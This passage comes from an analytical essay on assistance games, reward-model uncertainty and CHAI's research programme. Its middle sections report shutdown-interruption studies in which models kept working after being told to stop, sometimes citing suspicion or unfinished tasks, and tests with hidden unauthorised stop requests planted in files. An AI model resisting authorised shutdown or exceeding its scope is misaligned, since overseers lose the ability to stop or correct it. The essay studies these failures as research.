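where V is the variance due to real differences between the answers in a group and N is the noise in this answer's score. If V is 4 and N is 36, the weight is 0.1, so a padded answer with an unreliable 20.0 would have much less influence. On a safety dataset, the average squared error for the half of the answers with the narrowest ranges was 0.013, against 0.042 for the next best method. The abstract also claims less reward hacking, but the reported experiments only test how well the method predicts scores.

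*RewardUQ* (2026) compared several ensemble and Bayesian methods and found that none was consistently best. The network's size and prior training mattered more than the choice of method. Gains also shrank as models grew, which the researchers attributed to greater overconfidence in larger models. They did not test the methods in reinforcement learning.

All these methods turn the uncertainty back into a single training signal for each answer. The finished language model has learned from more cautious scores, but it still has no distribution over its objective that Ruth could change by objecting. The methods may well make its advice about descaling safer without giving it any new reason to accept correction.

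### What the uncertainty is about

| Uncertainty about | Example | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| A rater's next choice | 73% of raters pick the citric acid answer | Knowing more about each rater |
| The reward model's score | Five reward models disagree about an unusual answer | More comparisons of such answers |
| The user's request | Ruth hasn't mentioned which coffee machine she owns | Asking her |
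| The true objective | Raters may approve of advice that is bad for Ruth | Evidence from outside the ratings |

*RewardUQ* is about the uncertainty that comes from having too few comparisons. Duan and colleagues also model the randomness in raters' choices. With enough data, a developer could become almost certain how raters would judge any answer and still not know whether their approval is a good guide to what Ruth needs. The off-switch argument depends on the machine being uncertain about whether approval is a good guide, and a reward model that perfectly predicts raters' judgments gives it no reason to be.

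### Training a model to ask

Uncertainty about the request is easier to handle, because the user can usually resolve it. RLHF discourages questions when raters score only the next reply, so a developer has to score what happens later in the conversation. In the drinks example, asking is worth 9 and guessing is worth 10p, where p is the chance that the best guess is right. Training on final results should favour asking whenever p is below 90%. If questions annoyed Ruth more and subtracted 3 points instead of 1, training should favour asking only when p is below 70%.

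Laidlaw and colleagues suggest having another language model play the user for the rest of the conversation, but the developer then has to choose what the simulated users want. Suppose 95% of them want coffee, compared with 60% of real people, and asking first earns a reward of 9. Guessing coffee earns 9.5 on average in training, so the model learns not to ask. With real people, guessing coffee earns only 6 on average.

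A model that asks questions at the right moments may have learned to estimate p, or it may have learned only to recognise the kinds of request where asking scored well. It can also ask Ruth which machine she owns without any uncertainty about whether pleasing her is the right aim.

### Whether language models are already uncertain

A defender of preference fine-tuning can reply that a language model doesn't need a separate distribution because it learned one in pretraining. To predict what people write after a question about descaling, it has to allow for several kinds of coffee machine in roughly realistic proportions. If Ruth mentions a steam wand, an espresso machine becomes more likely. On this view, the model is already uncertain about what she means, much like the robot in the assistance game, although nobody programmed the distribution.

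This is plausible, and fine-tuning could make such uncertainty hard to see. Suppose the pretrained model assumes a filter machine in 60% of its answers and an espresso machine in the rest, and raters prefer the filter answer 60% of the time. With β = 0.1 in the RLHF penalty, the trained model gives the filter answer about 99% of the time. It looks certain, but the network may still contain a fairly accurate estimate of 60%.

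Researchers could test whether a model estimates how likely each interpretation of a request is by collecting requests from people whose meaning they know. Interpretations that the model rates 60% likely should be correct about 60% of the time. The model's behaviour should also depend on the estimate, so that when asking questions has greater drawbacks, it stops asking at a lower level of confidence. The strongest evidence would come from finding the estimate inside the network and changing it. If the model then asked more or fewer questions to match, that would show the estimate helps cause its behaviour.

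Passing these tests would show that the model is uncertain about the request, but not necessarily about its own objective. A model can predict that Ruth will object and carry on anyway. To show uncertainty about the objective, researchers would also have to find that her objection changes what the model tries to achieve, including in tasks unlike those it trained on.

### How models respond to being stopped

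Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that continuing would shut them down. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to comply, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate also fell to 2% once they said that this instruction took priority over all others.

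Thorstad thinks these results provide little evidence about catastrophic risk, because the study used one harmless task and the remaining resistance came mostly from one model. He also cites a Google DeepMind team that tested three leading models and eliminated the resistance by explaining to them how to shut down. Telling the models that they were being shut down so that a more capable system could replace them also worked. That explanation would hardly have reassured a model determined to survive, so unclear instructions probably account for much of the original result.

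*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of work. It inserted a request to stop into recordings of software tasks and recorded what a model did next. The recordings came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' conversations with coding agents. The model could check a digital signature to see whether an authorised operator had sent the request. In 63,000 tests of seven models, 0.8% of responses did not comply on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. For GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5, the rate was at most 0.3% on each.

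The researchers also ran tests without the signature check, and others in which they hid an unauthorised request to stop in a file or query result that the model read while working. The right response to these hidden requests was to keep working. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no signature check | Stopped for a hidden request |
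|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without the signature check, the models that ignored genuine stop requests most often were generally also the hardest to stop with a hidden request. A low rate of non-compliance can therefore mean that a model obeys anyone. The signature check seems to help, but the tests that included it also explicitly told models how to respond and reminded them that they could check, so the check may not explain the whole difference.

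In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

### What might explain the refusals

On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason models gave for not stopping was that the request looked suspicious (38.6% of non-compliant responses). Few of those responses used the signature check. A machine that reasoned like the robot in the off-switch game would have used it, since checking takes almost no effort and could prevent a mistake. Doubts about the sender can't explain every refusal, because on SWE-chat 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. Other responses said that the task came first or was nearly finished. In one case, Kimi K3 was told to stop because the budget was limited and treated this as a reason to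 hurry. Biyani and colleagues caution that a model's explanation may not give the real cause of its behaviour.

The wording of the request may be a better clue. When the signature check was available, models complied most reliably when told that the team had cancelled the task. Both a machine unsure of its objective and one that simply follows its latest instructions should behave this way. The first would treat the cancellation as good evidence that nobody wants the work, and the second would have nothing left to finish.

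Biyani and colleagues also did not examine whether a model would try to prevent a request from being sent, or how it would behave if it had acquired a harmful goal in training. Models may comply because they recognise that they are being tested. Two other language models, used as judges, easily identified the benchmark transcripts as evaluations, though they rated the SWE-chat transcripts about as natural as transcripts of ordinary use.

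None of these studies establishes that a model refused because it lacked uncertainty about its objective. Conflicting instructions, doubts about the sender and training that rewards finished work could also cause refusals. High compliance doesn't show that a model is uncertain about its objective either, because a simple rule to stop when told would have the same effect. Clark's argument about overseers applies to machines that treat their goals as settled, and Clark accepts that it is an open question whether today's leading systems represent shutdown as a loss.

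A more direct experiment would train two copies of the same pretrained network on the same tasks, but give only one an explicit distribution over its objective that it updates as people respond. Researchers would then interrupt both models with equally clear requests to stop, some from a person who knows whether the work is still wanted and others from a random timer. If the off-switch argument describes real systems, the uncertain model should stop more readily for the person than for the timer, by a wider margin than the other model does.

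## Whether assistance games can be solved at the scale of language models

To play an assistance game well, a robot has to plan over its own beliefs, meaning every probability it might assign to each possible reward function, as well as over the state of its surroundings. Before asking Ruth whether she wants coffee, for example, it must work out what it would believe after each answer, what it would do next, and what it might learn from that.

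The number of possible beliefs grows steeply with the number of reward functions. If the robot records probabilities only in tenths, it has 11 possible beliefs about two reward functions, 92,378 about ten, and about 20 million about twenty. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, earlier work on assistance games used at most about ten possible rewards, in small two-dimensional grids with goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones.

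Researchers had already tried deep learning on assistance games. In 2019 Chan and colleagues published a network with memory that helped simple simulated learners. In 2020 Woodward, Finn and Hausman studied another small game. The same year, Shah and colleagues showed that an assistance game has only one player once the human's policy is fixed. The robot can then treat the human as part of an environment it can't fully see, so standard reinforcement learning can in principle train it.

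### The Minecraft building game

Laidlaw and colleagues tested this on a much larger problem. In their version of Minecraft, a person and an assistant build a house together in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding either air or one of nine kinds of block. Only the person can see the blueprint, and the two don't talk, so the assistant has to infer the plan from what the person builds and breaks. They share a reward of +1 for each action that brings the building closer to the blueprint and −1 for each that takes it further away.

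There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, but the blueprints come from houses that people designed, so they have regularities an assistant can learn. The assistant needs little knowledge of the plan for some tasks, such as digging out a foundation once the person has marked its outline, but needs a lot to add the last decorations.

PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, at first produced an assistant that built almost nothing. An assistant that is 40% sure a block belongs somewhere loses 0.2 points on average by placing it, and early in training most of its guesses are less likely to be right than that. After some adjustments the assistant built 7% of the house, but one adjustment was to reward it only for its own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant may gain by stopping the person from building so that it can do the work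 itself.

### Prediction and search

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go by searching through possible moves. That kind of search needs to know what each move leads to and how good the result is. In an assistance game, both depend on a plan the assistant can't see, so AssistanceZero learns to predict them. One neural network reads the history of the game and produces four outputs:

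- the actions the assistant should consider
- the total reward it can expect from here
- the probability of each type of block at each position in the finished house
- the person's likely next action

The search tries an action for the assistant, samples a likely response from the person, and updates the predicted house. If the network is 80% sure that a position should hold stone, placing stone there is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. The search can also find that waiting is better, because the person's next few blocks may show where the wall ends. After each round of games, training adjusts the network to suggest the actions the search chose and to better predict the real blueprints and the person's actions.

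This avoids the explosion of beliefs because the network needs only ten probabilities for each of 1,100 positions, or 11,000 numbers, rather than a probability for every possible house. That works well here because the reward is a sum over blocks, so the expected score of placing a block depends only on the probabilities at that position. Ruth's preferences may not be independent in this way. Whether she wants milk depends on whether she is having coffee, and separate probabilities for each wouldn't capture that.

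The predicted house also partly addresses Chan's difficulty in interpreting his network. Researchers can inspect the house that AssistanceZero predicts the person wants, and the search uses that prediction to choose actions. But the assistant did just as well when Laidlaw and colleagues turned the search off after training and let the network choose actions directly. Without the search, nothing guarantees that the actions follow from the prediction.

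### The simulated player

The assistant trained only with a simulated player. To create that player, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 games, nine played alone and nine with help from an experienced player. They then compared eight models of how people build.

Models that simply maximised reward, including one that approximated Boltzmann rationality, predicted people's actions poorly and built far too quickly. They finished 99–100% of a house in ten minutes, while real players finished about 80%. Models trained only to imitate the recordings predicted individual actions well, but their small errors accumulated, and the best of them finished about 41% in the same time. The most useful models combined the two approaches by searching for rewarding actions among those a person would be likely to take. The one the researchers chose finished 75%.

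Assistants trained with the reward-maximising players performed worst when paired with the other simulated players. This fits the earlier evidence that a wrong behavioural model can do harm, though here the harm comes from training with the wrong partner. An assistant trained only with fast, efficient builders may misread a person who stops to look for the door.

### Results with simulated and real players

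The table gives average results on houses that the assistants had not seen in training.

| Simulated player | Assistant | Player's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | None | 200 | – |
| Imitation only | Best PPO version | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitation only | AssistanceZero | 158 | 27.0% |
| Imitation and search | None | 245 | – |
| Imitation and search | Autocomplete | 240 | 2.3% |
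| Imitation and search | Fine-tuned | 241 | 2.9% |
| Imitation and search | AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

The autocomplete assistant trained on games in which a simulated player followed a blueprint, but the researchers removed the blueprint from the assistant's input. It learned to predict the player's next action without the plan, much as a coding tool predicts the next line. The fine-tuned assistant then learned to copy the experienced player who had helped in the recordings. Laidlaw and colleagues tried 540 combinations of training settings for it, but it had only nine games with a helper to learn from, while AssistanceZero could train in simulation for as long as the researchers liked. The fine-tuned assistant's poor result may therefore be due more to the amount of data than to imitation.

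Sixteen people then each built one house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, once alone and once with each of three assistants. They weren't told which assistant was which. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the fine-tuned assistant at 1.7 and an expert human at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants liked how it learned from corrections. When it had built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

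That is close to what the theory of assistance games predicts, since the assistant treats a correction as evidence about the whole plan. The experiment shows that a network can learn this in a game with far too many goals to list. But everyone in the study wanted a house, and the assistant could see everything except the blueprint.

### The recipe for language models

Laidlaw and colleagues propose a similar game for language models, in which one model plays the user and another judges the result. Messages replace the building moves, and a written task replaces the blueprint. For programming, the hidden goal could be a set of tests. If the user can't see some of the tests either, the assistant has a reason to look for bugs that the user would never notice.

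Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) appear to have made the closest published attempt, in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They used a language model to summarise what users had wanted in real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They gave a simulated user one of these summaries and had it talk for up to five turns with an assistant that had no access to the summary. Two judges who did have access then scored the conversation from 0 to 10, and the average score was the reward for training the assistant with reinforcement learning.

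The trained assistants differed only in the simulated user they were trained with. One simulated user was a general language model with 14 billion parameters, prompted to act as a person. Another was the same model fine-tuned on messages from real users. Training with the prompted user raised the assistant's average score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But when 283 people compared the assistants on writing tasks, they preferred the one trained with the prompted user to the untrained original only 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user 58.1% of the time.

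Suh and colleagues attribute the difference to role-playing models being too cooperative and clear. Real people rephrase things confusingly, leave out steps and get annoyed. Using a larger model improved results significantly when the model was fine-tuned, but not when it was role-playing. On a benchmark of real requests, assistants trained with fine-tuned user models of 14 and 32 billion parameters beat the original 68% and 75% of the time, respectively.

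This carries out much of the recipe, but on a small scale. The main assistant had 3 billion parameters and started from a model already trained to follow instructions. It did not separately predict the user's goal or use search. Suh and colleagues trained it with an ordinary reinforcement learning method that compares the scores of several conversations, so any uncertainty about what the user wanted stayed implicit in the network. PPO had failed in Minecraft under similar conditions. Starting from a language model may have helped, since such a model already contains a lot of information about what people tend to want.

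Other researchers are working on better simulated users. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train the simulator to write replies that a judge can't distinguish from the real user's, instead of reproducing one particular reply. This is a sensible target, because Ruth could have answered a question about her coffee machine in many ways. They report consistent improvements over earlier methods on chatbot conversations and Reddit discussions.

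*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) used learned simulators to train an assistant with 1.5 billion parameters, and every trained version improved on the original. In some versions, the simulated user supplied the reward as well as the replies. This removes the need for a separate judge, but it could weaken the protection against deception that Laidlaw and colleagues wanted, because an assistant that fools the simulated user may be rewarded for it. The user's intent also served as the opening message, so the assistant had less to infer than in an assistance game.

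### Algorithms with guarantees

Theorists have meanwhile looked for methods that provably work. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell co-authored, studies a short game that repeats many times. In each round, the person knows what they want and acts, the assistant sees only the action and responds, and both receive the same reward.

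Suppose Ruth might want any of ten breakfasts, and she and the robot each have five possible actions. Ruth's policy assigns one of her actions to each breakfast, and the robot's assigns a response to each of her actions. That makes 5¹⁰ × 5⁵, or about 30 billion, pairs of policies. The algorithm avoids searching them all by using diminishing returns. The robot's policy gives Ruth a menu of responses, one for each of her actions, and adding another good option helps less when the menu already has several.

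Over T rounds, the method guarantees that

total reward ≥ (1 − 1/e) × best possible − loss,

where "best possible" is what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, and 1 − 1/e is about 63%. The loss grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. If the two players agree on a code beforehand, it grows only as about √T. Playing 10,000 times as many rounds then cuts the average loss by a factor of about 100, instead of about 10. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% in every such game, unless a widely doubted claim in complexity theory (RP = NP) is true.

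The assumptions are demanding because the person must follow the algorithm too, and the assistant must see the reward after every round. Ruth would need to score each breakfast honestly and choose her signals by a calculation she is unlikely to do. Her wishes may change from day to day, but not in response to the robot's actions, so the analysis doesn't cover an assistant that gradually changes what she wants. The 63% limit is a worst case, so a method could still do much better on ordinary tasks.

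### Teaching in one move

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) identified games in which a single action by the person can remove all of the robot's uncertainty. In their example, two blocks are stacked, and the person and the robot will each add one more. A wide shape needs both new blocks at the sides, while a tall one needs one at the side and one on top.

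Suppose Ruth wants the wide shape, the robot gives this a probability of only 20%, and she puts her block at the side. An ordinary IRL robot reasons that someone building the wide shape would certainly do that, and that someone building the tall one would do it half the time. Its confidence in the wide shape rises to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3,

so it puts its own block on top and builds the tall shape. If Ruth had put her block on top instead, it would have been even surer that she wanted the tall one. She has no move that gets her what she wants.

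If Ruth expects this and wants the tall shape, she would now put her block on top, because a block at the side might lead the robot to add another beside it. If the robot knows she reasons this way, it can conclude from a block at the side that she wants the wide shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that one round of such reasoning gives the best possible result if every goal has its own signal, signalling doesn't lower the reward, and both players are fully rational. Their algorithm checks the first two conditions, and its running time grows only in proportion to the number of goals and the number of actions available to each player.

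Many games fail these conditions. Ruth gave up 0.02 on her own cups when she made one coffee and one tea to teach the robot her tastes, so signalling left her worse off. There must also be at least as many actions as goals, but the Minecraft game has only about 20,000 actions for 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. Language offers far more signals, and Ruth could say "the wide one", but only if she has a clear goal and the words for it.

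A person who isn't trying to teach could also mislead the robot. If Ruth wants the tall shape but puts a block at the side without thinking, the robot will build the wide one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that people still have more control over a robot that responds strongly to their actions than over one that sticks to its first guess. That is plausible for someone who soon learns how the robot reacts, but the two researchers tested the method only on the block example, not with people.

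### Increasing what a person can do

Some researchers avoid inferring goals altogether. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) train a coding assistant to increase the user's empowerment, or how much the user's actions can influence what happens next. An assistant that writes the routine parts of a program lets the user reach the important decisions sooner, whatever the program is for.

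Their method starts with finished programs. It picks a random point in each one and finds the longest continuation that satisfies

P(continuation | text so far) > 2^(−η),

where a language model estimates the probability and η (eta) sets how cautious the assistant should be. The assistant learns to write that continuation and then stop. Suppose Ruth is writing a program to control her coffee machine. If the next three tokens are each 95% likely, together they are 86% likely. If the fourth is a water temperature with a probability of 50%, including it would lower the total to 43%. With η = 0.32 the threshold is about 80%, so the assistant writes three tokens and leaves the temperature to her.

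In simulation, with one assistant, the method's success rate was more than double that of the strongest alternative. Eighteen programmers compared the new assistant with an untrained model limited to 20 tokens per suggestion, and 78% said they would rather use the new assistant. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions and 6.2% of the untrained model's, and deleted less of what they had accepted from the new assistant. But this study used η = 4, a setting that people in a pilot had preferred and that lowers the threshold to about 6%. At that setting, the assistant could have chosen the temperature as well. Ellis and colleagues trained the assistant on programs written by a language model and tested it only on competition-style problems.

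Ellis and colleagues consider empowerment a special case of the assistance game that uses the person's influence as a proxy for their reward. The method doesn't need a list of goals, but it still needs a model of people because it has to predict what they would write. It also assumes that people would be glad to hand over whatever they do predictably. Ruth very predictably leaves the hob on, so a household version of this assistant might leave it on for her. The method also wouldn't help her much with a problem she has no idea how to solve, because the useful next step is one she wouldn't have taken.

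### Which obstacles remain

Laidlaw and colleagues have refuted the strongest form of the claim that assistance games are intractable by showing that a network can help with a goal drawn from an enormous set without listing every goal in it, at least when the goal divides into simple parts. The new theoretical methods help less with large sets of goals, because their running time still depends on the number of goals.

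Open-ended language makes even describing the goals difficult. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) proposes a game in which goals are written in ordinary language and can appear or disappear during a conversation. For example, a shopping assistant might infer that a shopper wants oat milk, add it to her basket and remove that goal, then learn that her visiting sister needs decaf. The assistant keeps probabilities for the possible goals it has generated so far. Standard methods for planning under uncertainty don't apply because they require a complete list of possible goals at the start.

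Modeling the person now looks like the hardest part. Eighteen recorded games were enough to do this for Minecraft, but Suh and colleagues found that a convincing chatbot can be a useless stand-in for a user. They also note that the simulator has to stay realistic as the assistant changes. People may talk differently to an assistant that asks good questions, and past conversations can't show how they would respond to one much more capable than any they have used.

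Serving many people adds a problem that a better simulator wouldn't solve. A model trained on thousands of users can learn that some are terse and others chatty, but each simulated conversation has one user with one goal, and the judge gives no weight to anyone else. If Ruth asks for help writing an angry letter to her landlord, the game as proposed rewards the letter she wants, regardless of its effect on the landlord.

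To show convincingly that assistance games work at this scale, researchers would need to compare them fairly with what developers already do. They could train three copies of one large pretrained model: the first by the best current methods, the second by reinforcement learning over whole simulated conversations, and the third in the same conversations but with an explicit estimate of the user's goal that it updates. Real people would then write down their goals and use all three models for tasks that take hours and have results others can check.

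If the second copy beat the first, that would support training on whole conversations, which developers could do even if they had no interest in assistance games. To show that the explicit estimate was useful, the third copy would have to beat the second. It would also have to ask better questions and respond better to corrections on kinds of tasks missing from its training, because Shah doubted that a network's uncertainty would carry over to them.

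## What the Center for Human-Compatible AI did after language models arrived

Much of the work on assistance games has come from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) or from people who trained there. Stuart Russell founded CHAI at Berkeley in 2016, with branches at Michigan and Cornell. It had as much reason as any group to keep working on assistance games after language models arrived.

### The plan in 2020

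Russell (2020), in *Progress Report*, described the centre's aim as turning AI research towards "provably beneficial systems" that people can still control as the systems approach or exceed human decision-making ability. In the "new model" he had proposed in *Human Compatible*, a machine is never given a fixed objective. The assistance game is one mathematical form of this model. Russell wanted the model to become normal practice throughout AI, so the centre's researchers sent most of their papers to major mainstream conferences. He also put most of the technical material into the fourth edition of his textbook, which almost 1,500 universities used.

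He accepted that AI researchers were unlikely to abandon fixed objectives without convincing evidence that the new model could replace them in practice. The centre therefore planned to rebuild standard methods, such as search and reinforcement learning, to allow for uncertain objectives. It hoped to demonstrate the rebuilt methods in recommender systems (which choose what people see on social media and similar services), digital assistants, personal robots and financial advisers.

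One open question on its list was when a machine should learn preferences instead of imitating behaviour. Language models made this question more pressing because their training begins with imitation. Russell also planned to study the information about people's preferences implicit in human-labelled data, and to handle uncertainty in the loss function, the quantity that training tries to minimise. Both topics apply directly to RLHF.

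The plan extended beyond one person and one robot to cover many people, several AI systems and changing preferences. The basic assistance game assumes that preferences stay fixed, and Russell warned that a machine built on that assumption might freely change them. For example, a robot that has trouble making filter coffee could gradually teach the person it serves to like instant.

### What the centre's reports list

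*CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022) covers July 2020 to December 2021, and *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) covers May 2022 to April 2023. The table assigns each output in all three reports to one theme based on its title. For the two later reports, it leaves out duplicates, theses, translations and articles for a general audience.

| Theme | 2020 report | 2022 report | 2023 report |
|---|---|---|---|
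| Assistance games, reward and preference learning | 7 | 12 | 5 |
| Language models | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Robustness | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Interpretability | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Policy, social effects and recommender systems | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Other | 6 | 19 | 19 |
| Total | 14 | 48 | 36 |

The first column isn't directly comparable with the others, because it counts 14 highlights, some of which are books or groups of papers. The share for assistance games and reward learning fell from 25% to 14% between the second and third columns, but with so few papers, chance or the way a few titles were sorted could easily explain the fall. The 2023 list also includes many papers by affiliated professors at other universities.

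Research on language models did not fill the gap left by the decline of value learning, at least up to April 2023. Only one paper had language models in its title, and it compared them with people at predicting the next token. Its first listed author was Lawrence Chan, who had earlier tried to extend assistance games. Chan also co-wrote a more general paper, on alignment from the perspective of deep learning, with Richard Ngo and Sören Mindermann, who had also criticised the older agendas.

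The centre's description of itself changed more clearly. For the 2022 overview, Russell and his staff reused the 2020 text almost word for word. They left in references to the centre's "first four years" and to a section on future plans that the new report doesn't contain. The repeated text is therefore weak evidence of what they thought in 2022.

In 2023 the center dropped the explanation of the new model. Assistance games came first in a list of five research areas, but Russell now described them as the study of how AI systems can best learn from human instructions, especially imperfect ones. His description didn't mention that the machine should be uncertain about its objective. The other areas were recommender systems, robustness against deliberate attacks, cooperation among several agents, and social effects.

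He presented proof as the main connection between these areas. He argued that people must be able to prove that a system will work in both expected and unexpected situations, not just observe that it seems to work. Language models fall short of this standard because nobody knows the principles on which a trained network operates. His example was Go programs that play better than any human. The centre's researchers had beaten them with a silly strategy that, according to the report, no human would fall for.

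Making AI "provably beneficial" had been part of the centre's aim from the start, but the emphasis had shifted. The best-known early proofs were about how a machine uncertain of its objective would treat people. The Go result is about whether a system can be relied on even when its objective is as simple as winning a game.

### Handing control to an expert

Among the centre's newer projects, the closest to the original idea is on a problem called Learning to Yield and Request Control. As CHAI describes it on its news page, an agent must learn when to act alone and when to let an expert take over. Khanh Nguyen, Benjamin Plaut, Tu Trinh and Mohamad Danesh built an open-source benchmark for the problem and compared several learning methods.

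The same four researchers applied the idea to goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system remains competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. Suppose Ruth's coffee was always in a red tin during training, and the robot learned to fetch red tins. In her new kitchen, the red tin contains tea. A robot that detected that the kitchen was unfamiliar could ask before fetching anything. CHAI reports that asking for help when uncertain mostly works, although current methods have substantial weaknesses.

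As in the assistance game, the robot should ask when the risk of a mistake outweighs the annoyance of a question. But this robot is unsure whether its training has prepared it for the situation, whereas the robot in the assistance game is unsure what Ruth wants.

An advantage of this method is that the designer doesn't have to supply a list of possible reward functions or a behavioural model, a requirement Ngo had objected to. Instead, the robot must reliably recognise when it doesn't know enough to act without asking. If it is 95% sure that red tins hold coffee when they actually hold tea, it will bring her tea when she wants coffee, without checking first. This method therefore fails when the robot is confidently wrong, as the original one does.

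This line of work has since expanded to include language models. Dillon Sandhu, an intern listed on CHAI's *Our People* page, is testing how well language-model agents yield control to avoid failure.

### Flattery, neutrality and conflicting preferences

Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman tried to reduce the sycophancy that RLHF leaves in language models. They penalised flattering answers using a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a property from a network's internal activity. Suppose a reward model scores a flattering answer 2.2 and a plain one 2.0, and the probe rates their flattery at 0.9 and 0.1. Subtracting half the probe's rating from each score gives 1.75 and 1.95, so the plain answer now scores higher. CHAI says developers could also use the approach against other unwanted behaviour.

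This improves the training signal but does not make the machine uncertain about that signal. The developers have already decided that flattery is bad, so the method depends on their judgement of what users need. It is closer to work on correcting rater errors than to work on giving a machine uncertainty about its objective.

CHAI's work on political neutrality is further from its founding idea. CHAI argues that AI systems urgently need a clear, consistent and practical definition of neutrality. Learning each user's wishes more accurately wouldn't provide one. Someone has to set a standard that applies to all users, because a chatbot that served each of them perfectly might tell supporters of opposing parties what each wanted to hear.

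Freedman and the philosopher Wesley Holliday argued that social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, should guide how developers handle conflicting feedback. This work retains the original focus on what people want and continues the 2020 plan to move beyond a single person. Two of the centre's students, Anand Siththaranjan and Cassidy Laidlaw, had worked with Hadfield-Menell on the related problem of hidden disagreement among raters.

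Scott Emmons, a former student of Russell's, contributed to the work on deception under RLHF and worked with an intern, Andrew Garber, on assistance games in which the machine knows things the person doesn't. Both projects dealt with the effects of private information.

### Where its members went

As of September 2026, the *Our People* page lists 15 former doctoral students among the alumni. Five work at companies that develop large AI models: Rohin Shah and Michael Dennis at Google DeepMind, Sam Toyer and Olivia Watkins at OpenAI, and Smitha Milli at Meta. Another five work at AI safety organisations; for example, Chan evaluates language models at METR, and Adam Gleave founded FAR AI. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Jaime Fernández Fisac and Dorsa Sadigh became professors at MIT, Princeton and Stanford, respectively. The other two joined or lead other companies.

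Fernández Fisac still publishes research on assistance games, including the 2026 work on teaching a robot in one move. Milli's entry describes work on objectives that make systems such as social media more beneficial. The page lists Anca Dragan as a Berkeley professor whose lab studies how robots can work with and around people.

Some entries are out of date. CHAI says Shah now thinks about ways to specify good behaviour other than reward functions, which would be a notable change, since he once taught the field about value learning. But in the same entry CHAI says his newsletter has over 600 subscribers, and Russell had already reported more than 1,700 in September 2020. The description is therefore probably at least six years old, and Shah may have changed direction well before ChatGPT.

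Doctoral students normally leave when they graduate, so these moves don't show that they rejected the centre's ideas. The centre trained many people who now work on the safety of language models, but it is harder to tell how much of its theory they took with them. Shah doubts that Berkeley's work on assistance games did much to make chatbots helpful.

### Russell's public campaign

By 2020, before language models became popular, Russell had published *Human Compatible*, spoken to general audiences, campaigned against autonomous weapons and advised officials in several countries. He thought solutions wouldn't matter if people ignored them.

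Russell's public work grew sharply after ChatGPT. He reported 29 invited talks in the 18 months to December 2021, including the BBC's Reith Lectures. For the year to April 2023, he reported hundreds, though that figure includes media appearances. He signed the open letter that called for a pause in the largest AI experiments, attended a meeting on AI at 10 Downing Street and met the staff of several US senators. He also spoke repeatedly with negotiators of the European Union's AI Act. According to the 2023 report, he played a major part in having recommender systems classed as "high-risk" while the Act was still under negotiation.

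The centre hired a policy fellow, Brian Judge, in May 2022, and later called ChatGPT's release an opportunity to pay more attention to regulation. Jonathan Stray, one of its senior scientists, helped write a brief to the US Supreme Court about social media. The brief argued that a platform's liability should depend on whether it contributed to harm, not on which type of algorithm it used. The centre feared that a rule based on the type of algorithm would discourage people from inventing safer algorithms.

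Regulation could also help Russell's research programme. In 2020 he expected developers to adopt uncertain objectives only if these led to better products. A law that required proof of safety would give developers another reason to look for designs that can be proved safe. But the law wouldn't necessarily favour assistance games, because their guarantees depend on assumptions about people that are hard to verify.

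### Whether the centre left its agenda or widened it

Most of the evidence that CHAI left its agenda comes from how it presents itself. Its 2023 report no longer described the new model, and human value learning was one of eight subjects at CHAI's annual workshop that June, alongside language-model alignment. None of the dozen items on CHAI's news page in December 2026 was about assistance games.

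But the news page is a poor guide to the centre's research, since it also omits *AssistanceZero*, which Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan published in 2025. In 2026 Russell co-wrote two theoretical papers with students Mark Bedaywi and Karim Abdel Sadek, one on algorithms for assistance games and one on inferring the preferences of a person who is still learning. Of the 21 graduate students on the people page, nine have entries that mention assistance, IRL, rewards or preferences. This count is rough because some students seem to have written their entries before they arrived.

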